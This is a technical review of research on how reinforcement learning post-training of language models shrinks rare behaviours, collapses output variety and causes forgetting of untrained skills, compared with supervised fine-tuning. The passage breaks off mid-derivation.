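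### Small samples miss rare behaviours

A real training run estimates the gradient from a small group of answers per prompt, often 8 or 16, so many groups contain no example of a minority behaviour. Lochab and colleagues describe a threshold at about 1/K, where K is the group size. Once a solution's share is well below 1/K, they regard its loss as practically irreversible.

Sampling doesn't bias the basic gradient. When B appears in a group of 8, it makes up at least 12.5% of the group, more than its starting share of 10%, and gets a correspondingly large push. Averaged over enough groups, these large pushes make up for the groups where B doesn't appear and gets no push.

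A run may not have enough groups for that. With 8 answers per prompt and 20 passes through the training prompts, the model produces 160 answers to each prompt. A behaviour with a constant share of 1% on a prompt has a 20% chance of never appearing there, and one with a share of 0.1% has an 85% chance. If it never appears, training on that prompt can't help it, though what the model learns on other prompts may.

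A behaviour absent from the group doesn't always lose probability, either. In GRPO the advantages in a group sum to zero, so in a softmax table the logit of an absent answer stays fixed, and its probability changes only because other logits do. Suppose the group contains A and the wrong answer, but not B. Training raises A's logit and lowers the wrong answer's by the same amount, so B's probability falls if A was more likely than the wrong answer and rises otherwise. In both cases A becomes more likely relative to B. A minority method on a hard prompt can therefore become more common for a while, even as its share of the correct answers shrinks.

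Chance also causes losses when no behaviour has a head start. Exact gradients would leave equally common correct answers equal. But when Lochab and colleagues trained a small softmax policy from a uniform start, GRPO amplified whichever correct answer its early samples happened to over-represent, and the policy collapsed to an arbitrary winner. (They compare the process to a Pólya urn, where drawing a ball of one colour leads to adding more of that colour. In the classic urn each draw matters less as the urn fills up, so the colours usually settle at random proportions. Training at a constant step size has no such brake.)

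Wang and colleagues prove a related result for basic policy gradients without a baseline, where the algorithm doesn't subtract the average reward. If a model already chooses only valid next steps on a graph, the expected KL divergence from a uniform choice to the model's choice stays the same or grows at each update. This is because random updates leave the logits unchanged on average, but the divergence is a convex function of the logits, so random movement raises it on average.

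By the end of training in their experiment, the small transformer produced only one path for each pair of nodes in 100 samples. Further training after variety had declined also lowered its accuracy on new pairs, so the loss of variety did some harm even to accuracy.

This effect is weaker in GRPO, which subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward. When every answer in a group passes, all the advantages are zero and the group causes no update. At 99% accuracy, that happens in 92% of groups of 8. The other 8% still produce updates, so the subtraction slows the random drift but doesn't stop it.

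Larger groups are a good test for sampling losses. If a behaviour survives with 64 answers per prompt but disappears with 8, with the step size and number of updates unchanged, small samples were probably responsible, since the drift toward frequent answers doesn't depend on group size. Repeated runs also help, because frequency-weighted updates favour the same behaviour each time, whereas sampling noise produces different survivors, especially when the behaviours start out nearly equal. Logging how many groups contain each minority behaviour is useful too, since it is hard to tell from the reward that a behaviour hasn't been sampled for thousands of updates.

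### The network may be unable to represent the filtered model

All the calculations of the optimum assume the model can represent any distribution. Real networks can't, and Dymetman argues that this makes a small β dangerous. If no available policy matches the filtered model, the pass rate dominates the comparison between imperfect policies as β shrinks. The objective then favours a policy with a slightly higher pass rate, even if it has lost most of the base model's variety.

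Dymetman illustrates this with five possible outputs, three of them valid. One candidate policy is close to the filtered model and produces a valid output 93% of the time. A second does so 98% of the time but puts 88% of its probability on a single output. From the probabilities Dymetman gives, the second policy scores higher than the first once β falls below about 0.064. The filtered model would beat both at a small enough β, but it isn't available in this argument.

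The effect on a minority behaviour can be large. Suppose, as an invented example, that the majority method has a 90% share and always passes, while the minority method has a 10% share and passes 95% of the time. An ideal model would remove the minority's failures and keep its share at about 9.5%. But if the network can choose between the methods and can't learn which of the minority's solutions will fail, it can avoid those failures only by using the method less. The pass rates then act like fixed rewards of 1 and 0.95, and the minority's share at the optimum is 3.9% at β = 0.05 and 0.07% at β = 0.01.

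Dymetman also trains a tiny model to show the collapse. The outputs are sequences of three tokens, each 0, 1 or 2, and a sequence passes if its first and last tokens match. Nine of the 27 possible sequences pass, and they make up about 35% of the base model's outputs. The trained policy is a bigram model, which chooses each token based only on the one before it, so it chooses the last token without access to the first.

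| β | Most common sequences after training |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 000: 37%, with the rest spread over many sequences |
| 0.2 | 000: 63%, 111: 20%, 222: 14% |
| 0.1 | 000: 97% |
| 0.01 | 000: 99.6% |

At β = 0.2, the policy mostly copies the previous token, which guarantees a match. It almost never produces the other six valid sequences, which together have a probability of about 49% under the filtered model. At β = 0.1, it almost always produces 000.

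The bigram restriction explains only part of this collapse. A bigram policy that always passes can use at most three sequences, because the middle token has to determine both its neighbours. A policy that copies the previous token could use all three, choosing among 000, 111 and 222 in the base model's proportions. It would always pass and would be closer to the base model than a policy that only writes 000, so it would score higher at every β. The final fall from three sequences to one must therefore come from the path that gradient ascent took.

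Another of Dymetman's experiments supports this reading. A trigram model trained from the base model still collapsed at small β, even though it can represent the filtered model exactly. Dymetman attributes this to the steep early gain in pass rate, which concentrates the policy on a narrow set of outputs before it can get near the filtered model. Starting from a solution already trained at a moderate β greatly reduced the collapse. This fits with the KL penalty's weak effect on rare outputs, since training first at a moderate β keeps those outputs common enough for the penalty to act on.

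Dymetman points out that other bigram policies come much closer to the filtered model, so bigram policies don't have to collapse. But the one with the lowest forward KL from the filtered model passes only 39% of the time, barely more than the base model, and few developers would accept that pass rate to preserve variety.

It is uncertain how much of this applies to large networks. Theoretical work that Dymetman cites shows that for some simple checks, no autoregressive model (one that writes a token at a time) can match the filtered model. But a large network that already uses two methods can represent a mixture of them. Making each method reliable without changing how often the network uses it is harder. Restricted capacity is therefore a more plausible explanation when the lost behaviour was difficult and error-prone than when it was as easy as the one that replaced it.

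One way to check whether limited capacity is the cause is to train a copy of the base model with SFT on samples from the filtered model. If the copy keeps the minority behaviour and passes nearly always, the network can represent what the RL run lost, so the cause is something other than capacity. If the copy keeps the behaviour but often fails when using it, limited capacity is a serious candidate, though too little data could produce the same result. In the RL run, the typical sign of limited capacity is that behaviours disappear in order of their pass rates, and do so faster when β is lowered.

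### Updates continue after a problem is solved

The drift toward frequent answers does more damage the longer training lasts. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) argues that standard recipes keep training well past the point where it is useful. The paper defines overtraining as updating on a problem that can no longer contribute much to the chosen measure of success, such as pass@1 or pass@256.

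In one experiment, Qwen2.5-Math-7B was trained on about 7,500 problems from the MATH dataset for 20 passes (epochs) through the data, with 8 attempts per problem and no KL penalty. The share of training weight on problems the model solved in 7 or 8 of its 8 attempts grew from 16.0% to 64.3%. After epoch 5, the success rate on training problems rose from 68.7% to 77.1%, while pass@1 on held-out problems stayed at around 72%.

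Between epochs 5 and 20, average pass@1 on two harder benchmarks rose only slightly, from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

For pass@256, Chen and colleagues argue that nearly all training is overtraining. If a model solves a problem once in 8 attempts and its true success rate is 1/8, its chance of at least one success in 256 attempts is already almost exactly 1. The value of a further gain in the success rate, s, is

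k·(1 − s)^(k − 1)

which is close to zero at s = 1/8 and k = 256. They go too far when they say this holds for any success rate high enough to produce one success in 8. A problem with s = 0.01 yields at least one success in about 8% of groups, and its pass@256 is 92%, so it still has room to improve. Their later calculation takes account of this uncertainty. It puts the expected value of an update after one success at about 3% of the value after none, which is small enough to support the general point.

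They then tested the idea by training only on problems with a given number of successes in 8 attempts. Training on problems with no successes raised pass@256 above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. Training on problems with more successes could lower it, and the declines grew with the number of successes.

This experiment varies both how close each problem is to being solved and whether training penalises failures or reinforces successes, so the results could reflect either or both. When all 8 attempts fail, training can only make those answers less likely, which frees probability for everything else, whereas when all 8 succeed, it can only make the sampled answers more likely, which takes probability from other correct ones. A run that reinforced only rare successes on hard problems would help to separate the two effects.

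Whether training updates on groups of all-correct answers depends on the algorithm. The basic method does, because it uses rewards of +1 and −1 without subtracting the group's average. GRPO ignores such groups, yet it lost nearly as much on MATH-500, a set of 500 test problems. Pass@256 was 96.2% for the base model, 93.0% after GRPO and 92.0% after the basic method. Updates on all-correct groups therefore can't be the whole explanation for the loss.

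Nearly solved groups still contribute to the update in GRPO, and dividing by the standard deviation gives them extra weight. When 7 of 8 answers are correct, the total upward push on correct answers is 44% of the push in a half-solved group before the division, and 66% after it. According to Lochab and colleagues, *F-GRPO* (2026) showed that easy prompts cause the strongest concentration among correct answers.

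A falling pass@256 can also hide gains. Chen and colleagues followed problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts and found that some became solvable, mostly early in training. Over time, a larger number of previously solvable problems became unsolvable. These results come from one training set and one 7-billion-parameter model.

In the three-outcome example, overtraining is the movement from 90% accuracy to 99% and then 99.9%, during which B falls from 7.7% to 1.0%. Overtraining mainly gives the other mechanisms longer to act. In a run, training reward keeps rising after held-out pass@1 has levelled off, and nearly every answer passes in a growing fraction of groups. If minority shares are still falling at that point, saved checkpoints will show how much of each behaviour was left when accuracy stopped improving.

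## Experiments in which the training mixture is known

People outside a lab rarely know exactly what data a released model was pretrained on. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) point out that this makes it hard to tell whether a behaviour comes from pretraining or RL. Several groups have therefore trained models on mixtures they chose themselves, given each behaviour a visible marker, and counted the behaviours before and after RL. These counts can be compared directly with the calculated shares.

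### Echo Chamber

Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025), in *Echo Chamber*, pretrained models with 150 million and 1 billion parameters from scratch. Nearly all of the models read general mathematical text plus worked problems from some of these datasets:

| Dataset | Examples | Solution format | Marker |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyGSM | 12.3 million | Python function | A fixed function name |
| OpenMathInstruct1 | 1.8 million | Python code in a longer answer | Tags around the code |
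| OpenMathInstruct2 | 14 million | Natural language | Neither of the above |

They then trained the models with RLVR on GSM8K's grade-school questions. Most runs used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an RL algorithm older than GRPO, with β = 0.001 and 8 answers per question.

In the 150M model pretrained on all three datasets, the TinyGSM format took over almost completely within the first epoch, which was also when accuracy rose fastest. By the end of the run, the majority answer among 64 samples was right about 5% more often than before, but pass@64 had fallen slightly. Models pretrained on other mixtures also converged on a single format.

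RL did not always favour the format that was most common after pretraining. After pretraining on TinyGSM and four passes over OpenMathInstruct1, a 150M model used the OpenMathInstruct1 format in 62% of its answers and the TinyGSM format in 28%, even though it had trained on fewer OpenMathInstruct1 examples (about 7 million, counting repeats, versus 12 million from TinyGSM). Within one epoch of RL, the TinyGSM format had displaced the OpenMathInstruct1 format.

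Doubling the OpenMathInstruct1 data to eight passes reversed the result. The starting shares were similar and TinyGSM answers were still more accurate, yet the model converged on the OpenMathInstruct1 format. Overall accuracy dropped during the switch and fell further near the end of training. The reversal also happened with GRPO, so it probably wasn't an accident of one run.

#### Comparing the outcome with the calculation

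Zhao and colleagues show each format's pass rate as a curve, without exact figures, but the starting shares are enough for a rough test of the formula. TinyGSM started at 28% and its rival at 62%. If the final shares were proportional to the starting share w times the pass rate, TinyGSM would have needed 2.2 times its rival's pass rate to end with an equal share. To reach 99% of the two formats' combined share, it would have needed a pass rate 219 times as high. That is possible only if the rival passed less than 0.5% of the time, so the formula can explain a shift toward TinyGSM but not a near-total takeover.

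If the network's limited capacity makes each format's pass rate act like a fixed reward, the optimal shares are instead proportional to w·exp(pass rate/β). At β = 0.001, TinyGSM would reach 99% if its pass rate were about half a percentage point higher than its rival's. At β = 0.01, it would need a lead of 5.4 points. (The training code also normalised rewards, so the effective β may have been different.)

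This version fits the results when Zhao and colleagues raised the penalty coefficient β from 0.001 to 0.01 for the model pretrained on all three datasets. Most of its answers still followed TinyGSM, but some remained in natural language. Pass@1 was about the same, and pass@64 stayed steady instead of declining. Removing the penalty gave similar results to β = 0.001. If w times pass rate were the right formula, the change to 0.01 should have made almost no difference. Alternatively, the stronger penalty may only have slowed the takeover, which would look much the same in a run of fixed length.

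Neither formula explains the reversal with eight passes when using the reported accuracies. But those accuracies come from GSM8K's test questions, and the reward came from its training questions. OpenMathInstruct1 derives from the training questions of GSM8K and MATH. After eight passes over it, the model may have memorised enough answers for this format to earn more reward in training than its test accuracy suggests. TinyGSM also derives partly from GSM8K's training questions, but this model trained on it for only one pass. Measuring each format's pass rate on the training questions would test this explanation.

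The results for the 1B models are harder to explain. The 1B model pretrained on all three datasets converged on natural language, initially its rarest format, even though its TinyGSM answers were more accurate at the start. Both formulas would have given TinyGSM a larger share than natural language, as would the tendency of policy gradients to reinforce frequent answers. On the mixture with four passes over OpenMathInstruct1, the 1B model converged on the OpenMathInstruct1 format, whereas the 150M model had converged on TinyGSM.

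The formulas don't account for changes in pass rates during training. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the larger model was better able to answer correctly in natural language. If so, its accuracy in that format may have improved faster once training began, and a pass rate measured beforehand would not have shown this.

#### Other training algorithms

The results of expert iteration were closer to w times pass rate. In each round, Zhao and colleagues sampled 64 answers per question from the current model, kept the distinct correct ones, and fine-tuned the original base model on them. The first round therefore trains the base model toward something close to the filtered model, though removing duplicates changes the proportions. After three rounds, the 150M model had shifted only mildly toward TinyGSM.

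Expert iteration gave lower accuracy than PPO, but not necessarily because the model kept several formats. Expert iteration also did worse on a model whose only worked problems came from TinyGSM, staying below 45% while PPO reached almost 60%.

GRPO also converged on one format, but less smoothly. In one run, the model seemed to be converging on natural language before it switched to TinyGSM. Accuracy dropped sharply during the switch, then recovered. Raising β to 0.01 didn't preserve the other formats under GRPO. Zhao and colleagues think this may be because their GRPO code added the penalty to the loss, whereas their PPO code subtracted it from the reward. A β that protects minority behaviours in one implementation may therefore not protect them in another.

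### When different prompts favour different behaviours

In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) designed a task where no single strategy works well on every problem, whereas on GSM8K one format could work best on every question. The problems use arithmetic modulo 11, with arbitrary symbols in place of the numbers. Evaluation problems give a starting value and a list of operations to apply, while inversion problems give the result and ask for the starting value. A forward strategy, which follows the operations in order, suits evaluation, while a backward strategy, which undoes them from the end, suits inversion. Each strategy can also solve the other type of problem, but with more difficulty.

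They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on 2,048 solutions to problems with 2 to 5 steps, choosing the strategy for each at random. GRPO on problems with 6 to 9 steps then raised accuracy on such problems from 47.0% to 95.7%. Within about 40 training steps, the model learned to use forward reasoning on evaluation problems and backward reasoning on inversion problems.

In separate runs, evaluation problems made up 50%, 75% or 90% of the RL data, and forward reasoning settled at about the same percentage of outputs in each run. In the 90% run, backward reasoning fell from half of the outputs to about a tenth, but the model still used it on the problems where it worked best. Someone who only counted strategies across all prompts might diagnose this as mode collapse.

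Krishnamurthy and colleagues also fine-tuned models on one strategy only, which gives approximate pass rates for each component. On the harder problems, before RL, the forward model solved 97.1% of evaluation problems and 10.7% of inversion problems. The backward model solved 11.9% and 38.9%. With equal starting shares and their β of 0.05, the two formulas predict these overall shares for forward reasoning:

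| Evaluation problems in RL data | w × pass rate | w × exp(pass rate/β) | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 55% | 50% | about 50% |
| 75% | 72% | 75% | about 75% |
| 90% | 82% | 90% | about 90% |

The version with fixed rewards again fits better. If behaviour followed w times pass rate, the model would still use forward reasoning on 22% of inversion problems, because some of those attempts succeed.

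In Krishnamurthy and colleagues' experiments, RL raised the backward model's accuracy on inversion problems from 38.9% to 96.0% but left the forward model's at about 11%. A developer who wants to predict which behaviour will come to dominate could therefore train a separate copy of the model on each behaviour, run RL briefly on each copy, and then compare their accuracy.

How the model divided prompts between strategies depended on the training settings. Raising the learning rate fivefold lowered the mixed model's final reward from 97% to 54%, roughly what the single-strategy models achieved. The model may have come to use one strategy on every prompt, though the final reward alone can't confirm this. Raising β to 0.1 restored the reward to 96% with groups of 8 answers, but with groups of 16 it stayed at 52%.

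#### Shares that move together across prompts

A model may also learn the same proportions of behaviours for all prompts. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B to answer multiple-choice questions as one of twenty named characters. Each question had a label from A to F, and each character correctly answered questions with a different set of three labels and refused the rest. No character dominated after fine-tuning.

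They then ran RL on questions labelled A, D and F. On a question labelled A, ten of the twenty characters answer, all equally well, so a calculation for that prompt alone would give each a share of about 10%. Instead, the only character that answers all three labels rose to nearly 100%. It had the highest average reward across the training set, although it tied with nine others on every question.

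Barzdukas and colleagues prove that exact gradient ascent without a penalty eliminates every component whose average reward is below the maximum, provided the components are fixed and training adjusts one set of shares for all prompts. They also prove that when several components tie for the highest average reward, the mixture drifts toward the most common of them. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* also covers this drift. A developer should therefore calculate average rewards over the whole training set as well as for each prompt.

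Another of their experiments came much closer to w times pass rate. In the fine-tuning data, 80% of examples came from a character that answered only questions labelled 2024, 15% from one that answered up to 2025, and 5% from one that answered up to 2026. After RL on questions labelled 2025, the character with the 2025 limit had an 81% share. The filtered model would give it 75%, because the character with the 2026 limit answers those questions equally well and the two would keep their 15:5 ratio. The rarer character kept enough probability for a second round of RL, on questions labelled 2026, to raise it to 96%. Behaviours with equal pass rates can evidently coexist through a short run, even if longer training would eventually favour one of them.

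### How rare a behaviour can be and still take over

In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) varied the starting probability of one exact output, a misquoted line from *Forrest Gump*, by using several Qwen models with and without prior fine-tuning on the quote. They then trained the models with RL, rewarding an output only if it contained the whole quote and reducing the reward for extra text.

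| Starting model | Share before RL | Share after RL |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.31% | 0.71% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.48% | 10.0% |
| Qwen2-7B | 3.52% | 99.9% |
| Qwen2-1.5B, fine-tuned on the quote | 7.96% | 92.5% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, fine-tuned on the quote | 14.04% | 98.7% |

The filtered model would produce the quote every time in all five cases. The shortfall in the first two rows comes from training. The fine-tuned versions of the same models show that size alone wasn't the obstacle. In groups of 8 answers, a behaviour with a 0.48% share appears in about 4% of groups, and one with a 3.52% share appears in about 25%. Even Qwen2-7B made no visible progress for about 40 steps.

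These results don't establish a general threshold. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct initially solved one competition mathematics problem in 3.9% of samples, slightly above Qwen2-7B's share for the quote, but RL raised its success rate only to 10.2%. Each success may teach the model less in mathematics because correct solutions can differ, whereas every correct quote reinforces the same words. The starting rate is also uncertain because it is based on five successes in 128 samples.

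Partial credit helped in both tasks. When Clay and colleagues rewarded similarity to the quote, Qwen3-1.7B reached 48.8%, but Qwen2-1.5B reached only 7.0%. On the mathematics problem, they used another language model to give credit for five intermediate steps, and the success rate rose to 92.2%. But they had written those steps for this one problem, so the reward contained much of the solution. Few developers could provide that much guidance for a whole training set.

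They also trained versions of the models *against* the target. These versions never produced the quote or the correct answer in the final evaluations, even when the reward gave partial credit. On the mathematics problem, though, the suppressed model's average reward rose to about 0.6, the reward for completing all five steps without the right final number. The model may have relearned nearly the whole solution except for the answer that the earlier training had suppressed.

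### Strategies the base model almost never used

The calculation starts from behaviours that the base model already has. In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) tested whether RL can also produce new ones. They pretrained a small transformer on an artificial grammar with 20 symbols. Each rule expands a symbol into a string or contracts the string back into the symbol, and the pretraining text showed rules applied one at a time. In RL, the model had to contract a long string to a single target symbol within 256 tokens. The reward depended only on the output's format and final symbol.

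On the harder problems, applying one contraction rule at a time takes too many tokens, so the model needs shortcuts. If one rule contracts "ae" to "c" and another contracts "bc" to "a", a valid shortcut turns "bae" directly into "a". At the two hardest levels, the base model solved none of 16 problems with 1,024 attempts at each. After RL, the model could solve such problems within 16 attempts. Valid shortcuts began to spread after about 5,000 training iterations and outnumbered single-rule contractions after about 12,500.

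Abdulsalam and colleagues argue that RL therefore does more than reweight existing behaviours. For complete solutions, this is true in practice, but zero successes in about 16,000 attempts is still consistent with an average success rate of up to roughly 0.02%. If only answers with shortcuts fit the token limit, the filtered model produces only such answers, however rare they were before filtering. It is more surprising that the model learned to produce them during training. This was probably possible because 60% of the training problems were solvable without shortcuts, so the model could earn rewards and learn useful steps before it could solve the hard ones.

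Rejection fine-tuning, which imitates the model's own successful answers and discards the rest, improved faster than GRPO at first and then levelled off. It also produced many invalid shortcuts, because it copied every step of a successful answer, including steps that broke the rules. GRPO reinforces a step when it appears in a larger fraction of a group's successes than of its failures, so it can suppress an invalid step even if that step sometimes occurs in successful answers.

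Models also discovered more shortcuts when their pretraining text contained longer runs of consecutive contractions. A control model that saw a similar number of contractions overall, but in shorter runs, discovered far fewer shortcuts. Measuring only the average share of contractions in the training data would not have revealed this difference.

The main result also held in Qwen3-4B trained to simplify logical circuits. Before RL, the model rarely solved circuits that needed shortcuts, even with 1,024 attempts. After RL, with 16 attempts per circuit, it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 out of 40 at four increasing levels of difficulty. On 7 of 9 circuits, it correctly applied a simplification that neither the earlier fine-tuning nor RL had required. It did not apply another simplification, with a different structure, on any of the 11 circuits where that one would have worked.

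RL doesn't always teach a model to combine operations it has learned separately. In *Primitives and Paths*, Qu (2026) taught three small models two operations on strings of digits, separately. All three performed each operation almost perfectly, but none solved any of 150 held-out problems that combined the two, even with 64 attempts at each. RL left two models at zero and raised the third, Gemma-3-1B, to an average of 47.6%. Before RL, Gemma had solved 6 of 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts. For the other two models, 100 worked examples of combined operations were enough to make RL effective. Krishnamurthy and colleagues likewise found that RL extended their model's ability to chain problems together only if the fine-tuning data had included some chained problems.

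### Small models and visible formats

In *Echo Chamber*, the preferred format changed between 150M and 1B parameters on identical pretraining data, so a developer can't use a small model to find out which behaviour a large one will keep. Experiments on small models are more useful for revealing mechanisms, and they can still show that a training recipe can eliminate a behaviour that works.

The visible markers that make behaviours easy to count may also make collapse easier. The first few tokens of an answer determine its code format or a character's name, so training can change how often a whole behaviour appears by changing one early choice. A method of proof or a political opinion may depend on many choices throughout the answer, and none of these experiments shows whether such behaviours disappear as quickly.

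Counting formats can also miss a loss of variety within a format. Zhao and colleagues pretrained one 150M model on TinyGSM alone, and during RL its outputs converged on one style of quotation mark around the text describing each function. Their natural-language category also includes everything without a code marker, so a garbled answer would count as natural language.

A model can lose formats without losing abilities. After RL on GSM8K, the 1B model pretrained on all three datasets used a smaller variety of formats than the base model, but its pass@64 on problems from AIME, a much harder mathematics competition, rose from 25.1% to 38.2%.

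Sampling temperature can distort even a simple count. In Barzdukas and colleagues' two-character experiment, RL raised one character's share from about half to nearly 100%, which should have roughly doubled accuracy on the questions that only this character answered. At temperature zero, where the model always picks its most likely token, accuracy rose only from 40% to 63%. In preliminary tests at temperature 1, it rose from 30% to 60%. Temperature zero had exaggerated a small initial imbalance between the characters, which inflated the accuracy measured before training.

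## Behaviours that the reward does not test

A developer who trains a model on mathematics usually wants it to keep writing code, following instructions and refusing dangerous requests. The reward doesn't score these behaviours. The KL penalty doesn't directly protect them either, because developers normally compute it only on answers to the training prompts. Whether the behaviours survive depends on how much the changes learned on those prompts affect the model's answers to other prompts.

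### SFT and RL compared on untrained tasks

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026), in *Retaining by Doing*, measured this in four Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They trained each model on one of three tasks: following precise instructions (the IFEval benchmark), answering general knowledge questions (MMLU), or combining given numbers to reach a target (Countdown). They then tested it on the other two tasks, on competition mathematics and on two safety benchmarks. A Llama model with 70 billion parameters wrote the example answers for SFT. For RL, they used GRPO with a pass/fail reward, 5 answers per prompt and β = 0.05.

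The table gives their results for the two larger models in percentage points. The drop is the average loss of accuracy on untrained tasks, so a negative drop is an improvement.

| Model | Trained on | SFT: gain / drop | GRPO: gain / drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | IFEval | 25.2 / 27.8 | 18.4 / 3.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | MMLU | 11.1 / 38.5 | 14.6 / −0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Countdown | 25.5 / 36.4 | 60.4 / −0.5 |
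| Qwen 2.5 7B | IFEval | 24.2 / 5.6 | 17.0 / 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | MMLU | 9.4 / 14.6 | 8.4 / 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Countdown | 10.4 / 29.2 | 29.2 / −0.3 |

GRPO differs from SFT in at least three ways: it trains on the model's current outputs, it usually has a KL penalty, and it weights each answer by its advantage. Chen and colleagues tested the last two separately. Removing the penalty made little difference, except in Llama models trained on IFEval, where it changed the balance between gain and loss. GRPO also caused the most forgetting in the table in that setting, so the penalty may matter when there is forgetting to prevent. Models trained on MMLU or Countdown with REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient method without GRPO's advantage estimate, also lost almost nothing, though they learned less. After REINFORCE training on IFEval, the Llama model lost 7.7 points on other tasks.

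They conclude that on-policy data matter most, and their best evidence comes from two other kinds of SFT. In Self-SFT, they sampled five answers to each prompt from the initial model and trained on the correct ones. Ideally, this produces roughly the filtered model, which is also close to the optimum for RL at a small β. Yet a 1B Llama model trained on MMLU lost 34.6 points on other tasks with Self-SFT and 0.3 with GRPO. The difference must therefore come largely from how training approached the target. When they instead generated fresh answers at the start of each epoch, Qwen models reached the accuracy of ordinary SFT with little or no forgetting.

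One proposed explanation is that on-policy training finds solutions close to the base model. According to Lambert's summary, *RL's Razor* by Shenfeld and colleagues found that KL(base, trained), measured on the new task, predicted forgetting with an R² of 0.96. Chen and colleagues found a much weaker relationship, with a correlation of 0.52, or an R² of about 0.27. One of their Qwen models lost 14.0 points at a KL of 3.0 after Self-SFT on MMLU, but only 0.9 points at a KL of 34.9 after GRPO on Countdown. This may be partly because longer answers accumulate more divergence, but even within a single task, a higher KL did not always mean more forgetting.

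### How much depends on the learning rate

In *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026) found that much of the gap between SFT and RL came from the SFT settings. They repeated the SFT runs with the learning rates in Chen and colleagues' released script, then with rates five or ten times lower. They also used smaller batches, which allow more steps in the same two epochs.

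| Model and task | SFT, script's rate: gain / drop | SFT, lower rate: gain / drop | GRPO: gain / drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, MMLU | 9.3 / 33.0 | 12.1 / −0.6 | 12.0 / 1.2 |
| Llama 8B, IFEval | 22.6 / 25.9 | 18.2 / 1.6 | 21.4 / 2.0 |
| Llama 1B, MMLU | 4.3 / 24.0 | 6.2 / 2.7 | 8.7 / 0.1 |
| Llama 1B, IFEval | 26.3 / 20.8 | 24.6 / 3.9 | 21.6 / 0.3 |

With the lower learning rate, SFT on the 8B model forgot no more than GRPO, though it gained about 3 points less on IFEval. On the 1B model, SFT still forgot more than GRPO. Joshi and colleagues left out Countdown because the released example answers contain no reasoning. This lack of reasoning may also help explain why, in *Retaining by Doing*, the 8B Llama model's win rate against GPT-4 on a chat benchmark fell from 41.6% to zero after SFT on Countdown.

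Chen and colleagues had tried a lower learning rate. It reduced forgetting, but the model never reached the same accuracy on the new task, even after ten epochs. They ran that test only with Self-SFT, so it doesn't show what a lower rate does when a model is trained on a stronger model's answers.

Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026), in *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, separated the two factors using distillation, in which a small student model learns to match a larger teacher's probabilities for every token. Either the student (on-policy) or the teacher wrote the training text, and training used one of two learning rates. At the lower rate, the average score on seven unrelated benchmarks changed by at most 1.3 points. At the higher rate, it fell by 11.2 to 14.0 points, whichever model wrote the text. On-policy text combined with reverse KL did reduce how much of the teacher's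 incidental style the student picked up. These results may not carry over to RL with a single pass/fail score per answer, because distillation gives feedback on every token.

On-policy training therefore doesn't seem necessary for keeping old skills, but it may be less sensitive to badly chosen settings. Joshi and colleagues compared SFT with self-distillation fine-tuning (SDFT), in which a copy of the model that has seen the example answer guides the model's own attempts. They looked for the largest gain each method could make while losing at most 3 points elsewhere. On bar exam questions, SDFT gained 18.5 points and SFT gained 7.3. On science questions and tool use, the two were about equal.

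Joshi and colleagues tracked the loss on the new task and the size of the weight changes, and neither distinguished runs in which the model lost old skills from runs in which it kept them. A developer therefore has to test old skills directly, preferably with questions that require written answers. At the highest learning rate, accuracy fell by 20 to 49 points on tests that require free-form answers but by only 3 to 8 on tests with fixed options. A model can still pick the right option when it no longer writes usable answers.

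### An old mode and a new one

SFT did not keep more old behaviour than RL, even though textbooks label SFT mass-covering and RL mode-seeking. To find out why, Chen and colleagues simulated training with bell curves, using forward KL to represent SFT and reverse KL to represent RL. The ideal distribution had an old mode with a 75% share, centred at −3, and a new mode with a 25% share, centred at 3.5. They scored each mode by overlap, the fraction of its area that also lay under the model's curve. They stopped training once the overlap with the new mode had risen by 0.9, or after 1,000 steps.

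In the first simulation, the model was a single bell curve that started near the old mode. It could reach the new mode only by stretching or moving away from the old one. SFT lost 0.64 of the old overlap and RL lost 0.70, as expected from the labels.

In the second simulation, the model had two bell curves. One was already near the old mode, and the other started at 0.5 and had to move to 3.5. This time SFT lost 0.12 of the old overlap, while RL moved the second curve and left the first largely intact. Chen and colleagues argue that a language model is more like this two-curve model, since it already has many behaviours and can adapt one without giving up another.

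The simulation supports this less strongly than it seems. SFT used a learning rate of 0.15 and RL used 0.01. At 0.01, SFT failed to learn the new mode, and Chen and colleagues tried no rate in between. The two methods may also have had different targets. SFT's samples came only from the new mode. The paper's main text describes RL's target as the new mode too, but its appendix describes it as the full mixture, in which the old mode has a 75% share. If RL's target had been only the new mode, the optimal policy would also have abandoned the old one.

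The protection has a limit even in the simulation. When the second curve started 4 to 6 units from the new mode instead of 3, RL began to lose the old mode as well.

### Losing share and drifting

Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan proved theorems about the effect in this simulation in *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training*. They distinguish two kinds of damage. In share loss, which they call mass forgetting, the old component stays the same but the model stops using it. For example, a model might stop writing French after fine-tuning. In component drift, the model still uses the old component, but the component has changed, so the model might write French as often as before but with more mistakes.

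The difference affects how to repair the model. If a well-chosen prompt brings the old skill back, most of the damage was probably share loss. Chen and colleagues cite work by Kotha and colleagues in which prompts recovered skills that had seemed forgotten.

#### Why SFT on new data removes the old share

Suppose both components are already correct and training can change only the old component's share, w. The model is

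q(y) = w·p_old(y) + (1 − w)·p_new(y)

SFT on new examples minimises KL(p_new, q), which is zero only when q = p_new, and that requires w = 0. If the components never produce the same output, q(y) is just (1 − w)·p_new(y) on every new example, so the loss is

−log(1 − w)

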